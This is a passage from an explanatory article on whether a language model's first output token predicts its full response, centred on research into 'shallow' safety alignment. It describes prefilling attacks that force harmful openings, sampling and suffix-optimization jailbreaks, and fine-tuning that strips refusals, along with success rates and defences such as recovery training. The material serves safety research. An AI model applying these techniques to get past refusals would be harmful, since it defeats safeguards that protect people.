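# Do First-Token Signals Predict What a Language Model Does Over a Whole Response?

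## What a first-token signal is and what it is asked to predict

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece, or token. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step, often hundreds of times per reply. Many safety tests, attacks on safety training and explanations of model behaviour focus only on the start of this process. For example, a researcher may count a reply that begins "I cannot" as a refusal and one that begins "Sure" as help, without reading further. A first-token signal is anything an observer can read at the first output position, and the question is how well it predicts what the model does over the whole response.

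### From prompt to response

A token is a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Before a user's question reaches the model, software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of it and adds marker tokens that show who is speaking. The pattern of markers is called the chat template, and it differs from model to model. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The first output position comes right after the template ends.

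At each position the network computes a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

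The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted by dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax. A lower temperature makes the most probable tokens more likely to be drawn. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. With sampling, the same model can begin its reply to the same prompt differently on different runs.

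Jurafsky and Martin give "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer version. It repeats this until it produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin apply to word sequences, gives the probability of the whole response as a product:

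$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

The first token appears among the conditions of every later factor, so it can tilt everything that follows. But each later factor is still a spread of probabilities over the vocabulary, and a great many continuations may remain open. The same point is easier to see for an outcome such as refusal:

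$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{y_1} P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(\text{refusal} \mid x, y_1)$$

A first-token probability is only the first factor inside the sum. The second factor, the chance of a refusal given that token, depends on the rest of the response and could be 0.99 or 0.5.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who the British head of state is. The model may begin with "The current year is". Its answer will then be Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 or King Charles if it is 2024, even though both responses start with the same four words.

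### Signals at the first position, and forced openings

The simplest signal is the first token itself, which is visible in the response. Its probability also shows how strongly the model favored it over the alternatives. In *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building dialogue agents, Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the top token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. The paper calls "I" a viable proxy for refusal, but this depends on how one model phrases its responses, since many helpful sentences also begin with "I".

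The model computes those probabilities from the hidden state at the first position, a vector that can contain information that is not evident from the chosen token. Researchers read the hidden state with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict, for example, whether the answer will be a refusal. They often score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case (here, a refusal) above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

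*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared two ways of predicting whether four reasoning models would refuse or comply in their final answers. These models write out their reasoning, called a thinking trace, before the final answer, so their first output position belongs to the trace. On harmful and harmless prompts combined, probes on the first hidden state predicted the outcome with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.97, while classifiers that saw only the first token of the trace scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

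A refusal direction is a direction in hidden-state space that separates refused from answered requests. The further a hidden state lies along it, the more it resembles the states that precede refusals. Such a direction may capture little more than how refusals are worded. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on knowledge questions. When the researchers converted a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The model opened nearly all its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the direction mostly picked up the word about to appear. A probe's success should therefore be checked against the text alone, as Ri and colleagues did.

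Reading a hidden state requires the model's weights, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small, openly available models. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

In prefilling, the experimenter forces the opening of a response by supplying its first tokens, usually one to ten, and the model continues from there. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, documents prefilling as a way to constrain a response; models that do not support it return an error. Because prefilling shows what a model does after words it might never have chosen, it cannot by itself show how the model behaves without intervention.

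*First Token Matters* (2026) describes two ways to intervene on reasoning models. One inserts a safety phrase of one to eight tokens, from "Safety" to "Let's think about safety first." The other adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the hidden state, but only at the first generated token.

### Why researchers stop at the first token

First-token signals are attractive mainly because they take less computation and labeling than full responses. One forward pass, a single run of the prompt through the network, yields the first token's probabilities and hidden state. A full response takes one pass per token and must then be labeled, usually by a judge, which is a model or rule that assigns labels such as refusal or harmful compliance.

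*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to judge responses to 330 harmful instructions. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a response judged harmful when an attack is in place. The paper quotes a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. If every response were that long, the 330 instructions would take more than 100,000 passes through the model and 330 judgements. A first-token test would take only 330 passes, though each uses more compute than a later pass because it processes the whole prompt instead of one new token. One judge is not always enough. Ri and colleagues ran four classifiers and counted a refusal only when at least three agreed.

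Speed matters more in a safeguard, which has to act before the user sees anything. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a safeguard that acts before the model writes an answer. It uses a set of tokens chosen in advance because their average probability rises most on harmful queries. For each new query, the safeguard measures how far the model's probabilities for those tokens are from a stored set of reference cases, and it returns a refusal if the distance is below a threshold. Multiple-choice tests can save time in a similar way, because a tester can compare the probabilities of the answer letters without having the model write anything.

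### Predicting, changing and settling the outcome

It is easy to run together three claims about the start of a response:

- the signal predicts the outcome on ordinary prompts;
- changing the opening changes the outcome;
- the outcome is already decided at that point.

To test whether a first-token signal predicts how a response ends, a researcher collects ordinary responses and compares the signal with each ending. Testing whether the opening affects the ending requires a different experiment, in which the researcher alters the opening by prefilling or by editing the hidden state. To test whether the outcome is already decided at some point in the response, the researcher cuts the response there, lets the model finish it many times, and checks whether the endings agree.

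*Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* covers the first two. A probe on the hidden state at the first assistant token predicted refusals with 93.1% accuracy on held-out cases, and altering those hidden states flipped the model's decisions. Neither result shows how the endings would vary if the same model ran twenty times from the same first token with its hidden states unaltered.

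Prediction can succeed even when the outcome is not yet determined, as in this invented example. A model answers 100 prompts once each. The experimenter then keeps only the first token of each response and has the model complete it 20 times.

| Prompts | First token | Refusals in the single run | Refusals in 20 reruns of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 plainly harmful | "I" | 45 | 20 |
| 45 plainly harmless | "Sure" | 0 | 0 |
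| 10 borderline | "I" | 5 | about 10 |

The rule "a reply that starts with 'I' is a refusal" gets 95 of the 100 single runs right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases, is also 95%, because it correctly labels all 50 refusals and 45 of the 50 other replies. Its AUROC is also 0.95. But for the ten borderline prompts, the first token doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse. The reply is about equally likely to begin "I can't help with that" or "I can see why you ask, and here is how it works".

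High accuracy does limit how common such prompts can be. When a prompt's response is equally likely to end either way, the rule is wrong about half the time, so if it makes five errors in 100 prompts, there can be at most about ten of them. But safety testers most want to know about these borderline prompts, which have little effect on overall accuracy when most of the test set is easy.

(Balanced accuracy guards against a different illusion. If 90 of 100 prompts end in refusal, a rule that always predicts refusal has a plain accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.)

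The table also doesn't show what a forced opening would do. If the experimenter prefilled "Sure" on the 45 plainly harmful prompts, the model might continue "Sure, I understand the question, but I can't help", in which case the first token predicts the outcome without influencing it. Or the model might comply every time, which would show that changing the first token can reverse the outcome even when all 20 reruns after the model's own "I" ended in refusal.

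Settling early is not a fault in itself, because, as Ri and colleagues point out, some prompts are clear enough to make the correct decision trivial. An uncertain token also doesn't always mark a real choice. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), a study of how models learn to reason, found that positions where the model is uncertain are often choices between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". The researchers resampled after each candidate token to find out which choices changed the result.

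### Drift, recovery and reversal

The rest of a response can differ from its opening in several ways. One is drift, a gradual change in behaviour with no single turning point. For example, a model asked to summarise a report might keep to the text at first, then add a small embellishment in each paragraph, until the final paragraph describes findings that are not in the report.

Recovery is a return to safe behaviour after a harmful or compliant opening. For example, a reply to a harmful request might start "Sure, here is how", continue for half a sentence, and then break off with "Actually, I can't help with this." A test based only on the opening would count this reply as harmful. A reversal is unsafe behaviour after an opening that pointed to refusal, as when a reply says "I can't give instructions for that. In general terms, though, the steps are" and then lists the steps. The same test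 would wrongly count this reply as safe.

Bigelow and colleagues use the word "drift" more broadly. They resample at every token of a response, record the distribution of final answers each time, and measure its distance from the distribution at the start. They count both a sudden jump and a gradual increase in that distance as drift.

An agent is a model that can act by calling other programs. With an agent, the departure may come many steps after the first message, so the thing to examine is the trajectory, which is the full series of the agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task.

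### Base models, aligned models and KL divergence

Much of the interest in first tokens comes from comparing a model before and after safety training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and the result is the base model. Further training on instructions and on human preferences makes it helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests; the result is the aligned model. Since both give probabilities over the same vocabulary, a researcher can feed them the same prompt and the same partial response and measure how far apart their predictions lie. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

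$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the aligned model's probability for token $v$ and $Q(v)$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If the aligned model gives "I" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 at the first position, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence there is about 1.15 with natural logarithms. If both models give the same two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 at the fiftieth position, the divergence there is zero. Qi and colleagues computed the divergence at each position to find where safety training had changed a model. They call a change that is mainly in the first few tokens shallow safety alignment.

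## Refusals in Llama 2 and Gemma: safety training concentrated in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in 2024, after experiments on two families of openly available models, Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) and Gemma (Google, early 2024). Other researchers had already noticed that fine-tuning changes the start of a response most. Lin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had found that aligned and base models become more alike as a response gets longer. Qi and colleagues applied this observation to safety and used it to explain several known ways of getting past a model's refusals. They note in the published version that it does not explain all of them. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

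### A refusal phrase makes a base model refuse

The paper's 330 harmful requests come from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The researchers counted only a 5 as harmful, so a 4 counts as safe in all the paper's rates.

The aligned models began nearly all their responses with the same few refusal phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". The judge found none of the Llama model's responses to these requests harmful. The opening phrase therefore nearly always matched the outcome, but this was an easy test because there were hardly any harmful responses to distinguish from refusals.

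Qi and colleagues prefilled the two base models' responses with one of five refusal phrases to test whether the opening also affects the outcome. The table shows the share of responses that the judge found harmful.

| Prefilled phrase | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
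| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the best phrase, the base models were almost as safe as the aligned ones. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that base models learn from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they declined.

The exact wording of the forced opening matters a good deal. After "I cannot", about one in six of the Llama base model's responses were reversals, meaning they still ended up harmful. Adding the word "fulfill" cut that to about one in twenty. So two tokens may not be enough to determine the outcome, even when a forced opening has a large effect on it.

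The result also suggests that a developer could make a base model look safe by teaching it to open with one of these phrases and changing nothing else.

### Measuring where training changed the model

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model, one token position at a time:

1. For each of the 330 requests, they had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused write a harmful answer.
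2. They gave the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer to both models and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for token $k$.
3. They repeated this for each position and plotted the divergence against $k$.

In symbols, with $x$ for the request and $y_{<k}$ for the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, the quantity is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

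At the first position, the context contains only the request. The aligned model predicts a refusal and the base model often doesn't, so the divergence between their predictions is large. At later positions, the context also includes the beginning of a harmful answer. The divergence there was much smaller for both Llama and Gemma, and the aligned models predicted the next token much as a model without safety training would.

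Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Split a harmful response $h$ into its first token $h_1$ and everything after it, $h_{>1}$:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

This model never writes the harmful response on its own, so it gets a perfect score on any test that only samples its responses. But safety training has changed only the probability of the first harmful token. If that token gets into the response some other way, the model is certain to write the rest.

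Real models are less extreme. If the first factor is 0.01 and the second is 0.9, the harmful response has a probability of 0.009, and most tests would miss it. Drawing 200 samples would still give about an 84% chance of seeing it at least once. Qi and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why repeated sampling under varied settings can produce harmful responses from models that normally refuse.

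### Limits of the KL curve

The researchers supplied the harmful text themselves, so the curve describes how the models would continue an answer that the aligned model would hardly ever begin. It doesn't measure how often ordinary responses change course, so a model with this curve might stick to every refusal it starts or abandon one in twenty.

A falling curve is also not peculiar to harmful requests. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper from a 2026 conference, ran the comparison on harmless instructions too, and the divergence fell there as well. They also listed the tokens to which the base model most often gave a higher probability than the aligned model. Most were brackets, line breaks, quotation marks and other formatting. Part of the early divergence must therefore come from how a chat assistant starts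 any reply. (For this comparison they paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned model of the earlier Llama 3 release, so differences between the releases may also have contributed.)

### Fine-tuning removes refusals at the same positions

If safety training mainly changes the opening of a response, a little further training on openings should undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (single adjustments of the model's weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

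They then broke the process down by token position. The loss, which measures how improbable each training token is under the model, was highest at the first few tokens, as was the size of the gradient, which determines how much training changes the weights. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model, measured on the fine-tuned model's own responses, was also largest at the start. This fits the two-factor example. The aligned model gave compliant openings very low probabilities, so training had a lot to change there. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model already gave the rest of it fairly high probabilities.

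Harmless training data had the same effect, but weaker. Ten gradient steps on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised the harmful share from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. On a dataset of database queries, the share rose to 13.6% and then 14.9%. The aligned model had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in these datasets start directly with the content. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates accidentally damage the refusal openings.

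### Protecting the first five tokens

A direct test of the explanation is to fine-tune on the same harmful data while holding only the opening in place. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that limits how far each token's probability can move from its value in the aligned model, with a separate limit for each position:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

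Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit at position $t$. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing up the probability of each training token. The new objective pushes just as hard at first, but the push weakens as the token's probability rises above its value in the original aligned model, and it weakens sooner where $\beta_t$ is large. If training has already made a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, the push is about 2% of its ordinary strength when $\beta_t = 2$ and about 89% when $\beta_t = 0.1$.

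The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so fine-tuning could change everything after the fifth token almost freely. The table compares this setting with uniform limits on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its two columns come from separate training runs, one on the harmful examples and one on school maths problems.

| Limit during fine-tuning | Harmful responses | Maths accuracy |
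|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak after | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Weak on all tokens (0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Medium on all tokens (0.5) | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong on all tokens (2.0) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Protecting the first five tokens kept the share of harmful responses from Llama 2 at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without a limit. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The weak uniform limit barely helped, so the form of the objective doesn't explain the result. The strong uniform limit was even safer, but the model then failed to learn maths. The medium limit came fairly close to the five-token version on both safety and maths, so the case for singling out the first five tokens is less clear than the comparison with no limit suggests.

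The result also depends on a learning-rate warm-up. The limit has no effect at the first step, when the two models are identical, so the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, 29.1% of responses were harmful. The warm-up did not help ordinary fine-tuning, after which 89.4% of responses were harmful.

These rates come from responses that the model began itself. They are good evidence that the opening controls the outcome in such responses, since the later tokens were free to change and the model still refused. But the objective only preserves a shallow safeguard. Deepening it takes a different kind of training, which trains the model to recover from harmful openings.

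### Why safety training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute this concentration in the first few tokens to standard safety training, which doesn't reward a model for refusing later in a response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, and people who write refusals naturally put them at the start rather than halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and a reward model scores them. Once the model opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would have written after one.

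Preference data, which pairs a better response with a worse one, may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by another group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the signal distinguishing the better response often lies in its early tokens.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the argument about RLHF into a proof. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. The part of the training gradient that comes from position $t$ is then

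$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Training changes the model's choice at a position only to the extent that the choice affects the expected harm. For example, if a model begins with either "I", after which it always refuses, or "Sure", after which it always complies, the first token sets the expected harm to 0 or 1. Later tokens can't change it, so the covariance at every later position is zero and training doesn't change the model's choices there. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the harm no longer depends on the tokens.

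Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, and that more data or better optimization would not make it deeper. Later tokens get zero gradient only if the early tokens fully determine whether the response is harmful. If the early tokens mostly determine it, the later gradients are small but not zero. For a borderline request, where "I" can lead to either help or refusal, the horizon after which harm is already determined comes later in the response.

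This argument doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, where every token of the example refusal provides a training signal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on an entire refusal still changes mainly at its start because the base model can already write the rest. They call this autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue whatever kind of text it has begun. Formally, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$.

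The effect on training follows from the standard loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The gradient with respect to that token's score has size $1-p$. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of a refusal and gives the twentieth word 0.99, the gradients have sizes 0.98 and 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradients at later tokens stay small over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

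Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities that the base models of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. The average rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of answer, but only to around 0.5. They note that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. But a probability of 0.5 leaves a push of 0.5, far more than the near-zero push in the idealized case. The pushes could still cancel out over many examples if the base model's probabilities matched how often each wording occurs in the training data, but the proof doesn't use this argument. The same tendency can also sustain harmful text, and Lyu and colleagues found that a disturbance late in a response can turn it harmful even after a long refusal.

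Bach and colleagues attribute the concentration to how models learn from sequences in general. Early tokens affect the predictions at all later positions, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. Later tokens contribute only to their own part, and their signal has to pass through a longer context. This would explain why the divergence falls on harmless prompts too. But pretraining has the same structure, and models still learn to predict late tokens well, so the structure can't be the whole explanation.

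Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, looked for a cause in the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained a probe to tell 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones, and it was more than 98% accurate at the end of the prompt. When they forced the response to begin with a compliant phrase, the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance. They conclude that the compliant wording overwrites the model's representation of harmful intent.

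Another possible reading is that the information has moved to a different direction in hidden-state space, which can make a probe trained at one position fail at the next. Zhou and colleagues later train a second probe on hidden states from many points in the response, including points after compliant openings. This probe could only succeed if some of the information is still there.

### Newer models and other training methods

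Bach and colleagues found the same pattern on HEx-PHI in Llama 3.1 8B, which came out a year after Llama 2. The divergence was about 1.8 at the first tokens and fell to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) gives related evidence about which words matter. It describes a fine-tuning method that, much like the constrained objective, protects a small set of "safety tokens", selected separately for each model. The top ten for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B included "I", "request", "fulfill", and "cannot" or its parts. Refusals typically open with these words, but the lists also contain fillers such as "is" and "with", and they don't show where in a response the tokens matter.

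Results under other training methods are more varied. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages, measuring how strongly each method suppressed each token in 200 unsafe responses. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, so even standard DPO had some effect far from the opening. DPO may have an advantage here over RLHF as Young describes it, because the rejected responses in its training pairs expose the model to harmful text that it would rarely write itself.

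*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The paper compares aligned and unaligned models that both write such assessments. Their predictions differ throughout the assessment, differ most around the token that indicates the decision, and then converge. The difference is still concentrated, but later in the response, so a first-token test of this model would measure it before the difference is largest.

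Training can also change where in the network a refusal arises. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety before deciding, and a preference method called ORPO. In the Llama and Qwen models, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning and after ORPO. After fine-tuning on the safety-reasoning examples, it strengthened gradually from layer to layer. The researchers didn't measure how these patterns varied with token position, so a refusal that draws on many layers could still depend on the first few words.

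The clearest exception to the falling curve comes from *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety with rewards that a program can check. The divergence from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety data but remained very low on general data. The change was therefore specific to safety, unlike the change in Bach and colleagues' curves.

Young argues that even a sustained divergence from the base model is weak evidence of deep safety. All positions share the same weights, so an update that targets the first token also shifts the predictions at the hundredth. Young proves that, beyond the harm horizon, these side effects have no correlation with harm. An aligned model could therefore differ from its base model late in a response without being more likely to stop a harmful answer. To distinguish deep safety from such side effects, Young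 proposes also measuring the probability that the model begins to refuse at each position in a harmful response.

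## Forced openings and training models to recover

Prefilling a response with the start of a harmful answer is close to the measurement Young proposes. The request stays the same, so any difference in the outcome is an effect of the opening.

### How much of a response follows from its opening

For their prefilling test, Qi and colleagues reused the 330 pairs of harmful requests and answers from their KL curve. They forced the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest. The judge found none of the model's responses harmful without forcing, 42.1% with five forced tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Five tokens therefore had about three-quarters of the effect of 40, and the last 20 made almost no difference.

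The same figures show that a harmful opening often didn't lead to a harmful answer. After five forced tokens, 58% of responses were not judged harmful, so predicting a harmful response from those tokens would have been wrong more often than right. After 40 tokens, 43% were still not judged harmful. Some of these responses may have been vague or partial answers rather than refusals, because a response counted as harmful only if the judge gave it the highest harmfulness score.

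Other models follow a forced opening more readily. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model, and 81.5% of its responses were harmful after ten forced tokens. The share fell to 68.5% after 40, so more forced text doesn't always mean more harm, perhaps because a longer passage makes it plainer that the answer is harmful. In the largest comparison so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 prefilling strategies on 50 open-weight models. All of the models gave harmful responses, often to more than 95% of requests when a request counted if any attempt succeeded.

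### Which part of the response matters

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the internals of small open models to find where a forced opening takes effect. Forcing Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin its response with a short affirmative phrase cut its refusals on 100 harmful requests from 100 to 3. The effect was weaker in two bigger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% in Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3.

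Kwon then tried to bring refusals back in the 1.5-billion-parameter model by adding a "harm direction" to its hidden states. This direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The test covered the forced words and the next 18 tokens, and Kwon varied where in this stretch to add the direction:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| The whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
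| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The first half is only about ten tokens long, so the result supports the view that the opening matters most. But changing the first position alone had little effect. Some of the recovery came from the disturbance itself, since in a repeat on new requests, a random direction restored 13% of refusals, compared with 42% for the harm direction of the same size.

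A forced opening might switch off a safety mechanism, or it might just give the model a text to continue. To compare these explanations, Kwon blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens, between the early part of the response and the forced words. In a base model, which has no safety training to switch off, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency.

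### Training on answers that change course

If a model complies after a harmful opening because its safety training never covered that situation, a developer can add the situation to the training. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and it learns to write the refusal from there:

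$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$ to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives this second term most of the weight.

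The examples read strangely because the refusal interrupts the harmful answer, sometimes mid-step. Ordinary safety training hardly ever includes such text. Meta's full training procedure for Llama 2 isn't public, so Qi and colleagues applied the recipe to the finished chat model instead of training a new one. Fang and colleagues later used the same recipe and settings on Llama 3. The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after recovery training.

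| Forced tokens | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% | 81.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% | 78.8% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% | 68.5% | 0.6% |

The training made Llama 2 only slightly less useful. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it. The trained model also diverged more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, as one would expect if the training affected more than the first few tokens.

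Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't force the opening directly. When the researchers sampled responses under many settings, the share of requests that led to harmful responses fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. When an algorithm optimized text that was added to the request, the share fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. The algorithm searches for text that makes an affirmative opening likely, but since some of these attacks still succeeded, the text may also affect what comes after the opening.

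### What a compliant opening means after recovery training

A test that counts a compliant opening as a harmful response is right only when the rest of the response is harmful. With five forced tokens, the original Llama 2 gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time, so the test would be wrong more than half the time. After recovery training, the same openings led to harmful responses 2.8% of the time, and the test would be wrong in about 97 of 100 cases.

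On ordinary prompts, the first token may still predict the outcome well. Half of the recovery examples teach the model to refuse from the start, so it should rarely open with compliance when a request is harmful. A first-token test would probably give nearly the same result for both models. Yet after 40 forced tokens, the original model is more than twelve times as likely to give a harmful response. The test can't detect this difference because the training changed how the model continues after a compliant opening, and the first token only shows how the response starts.

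A compliant opening also means different things for different requests. The recovery-trained model still has to begin with words such as "Sure" when it helps with a harmless task, and the rest of that answer should also be compliant. An observer who doesn't know how a developer trained the model, or whether the request is harmful, can't tell from the opening alone whether the model will go on to comply.

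### Harmful text hundreds of tokens long

Qi and colleagues forced at most 40 tokens, well within the range of their training examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 2,500 tokens. Strong models rarely write harmful answers of that length, so the researchers collected them from a model they had fine-tuned to comply. They forced the first part of each answer, let the tested model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

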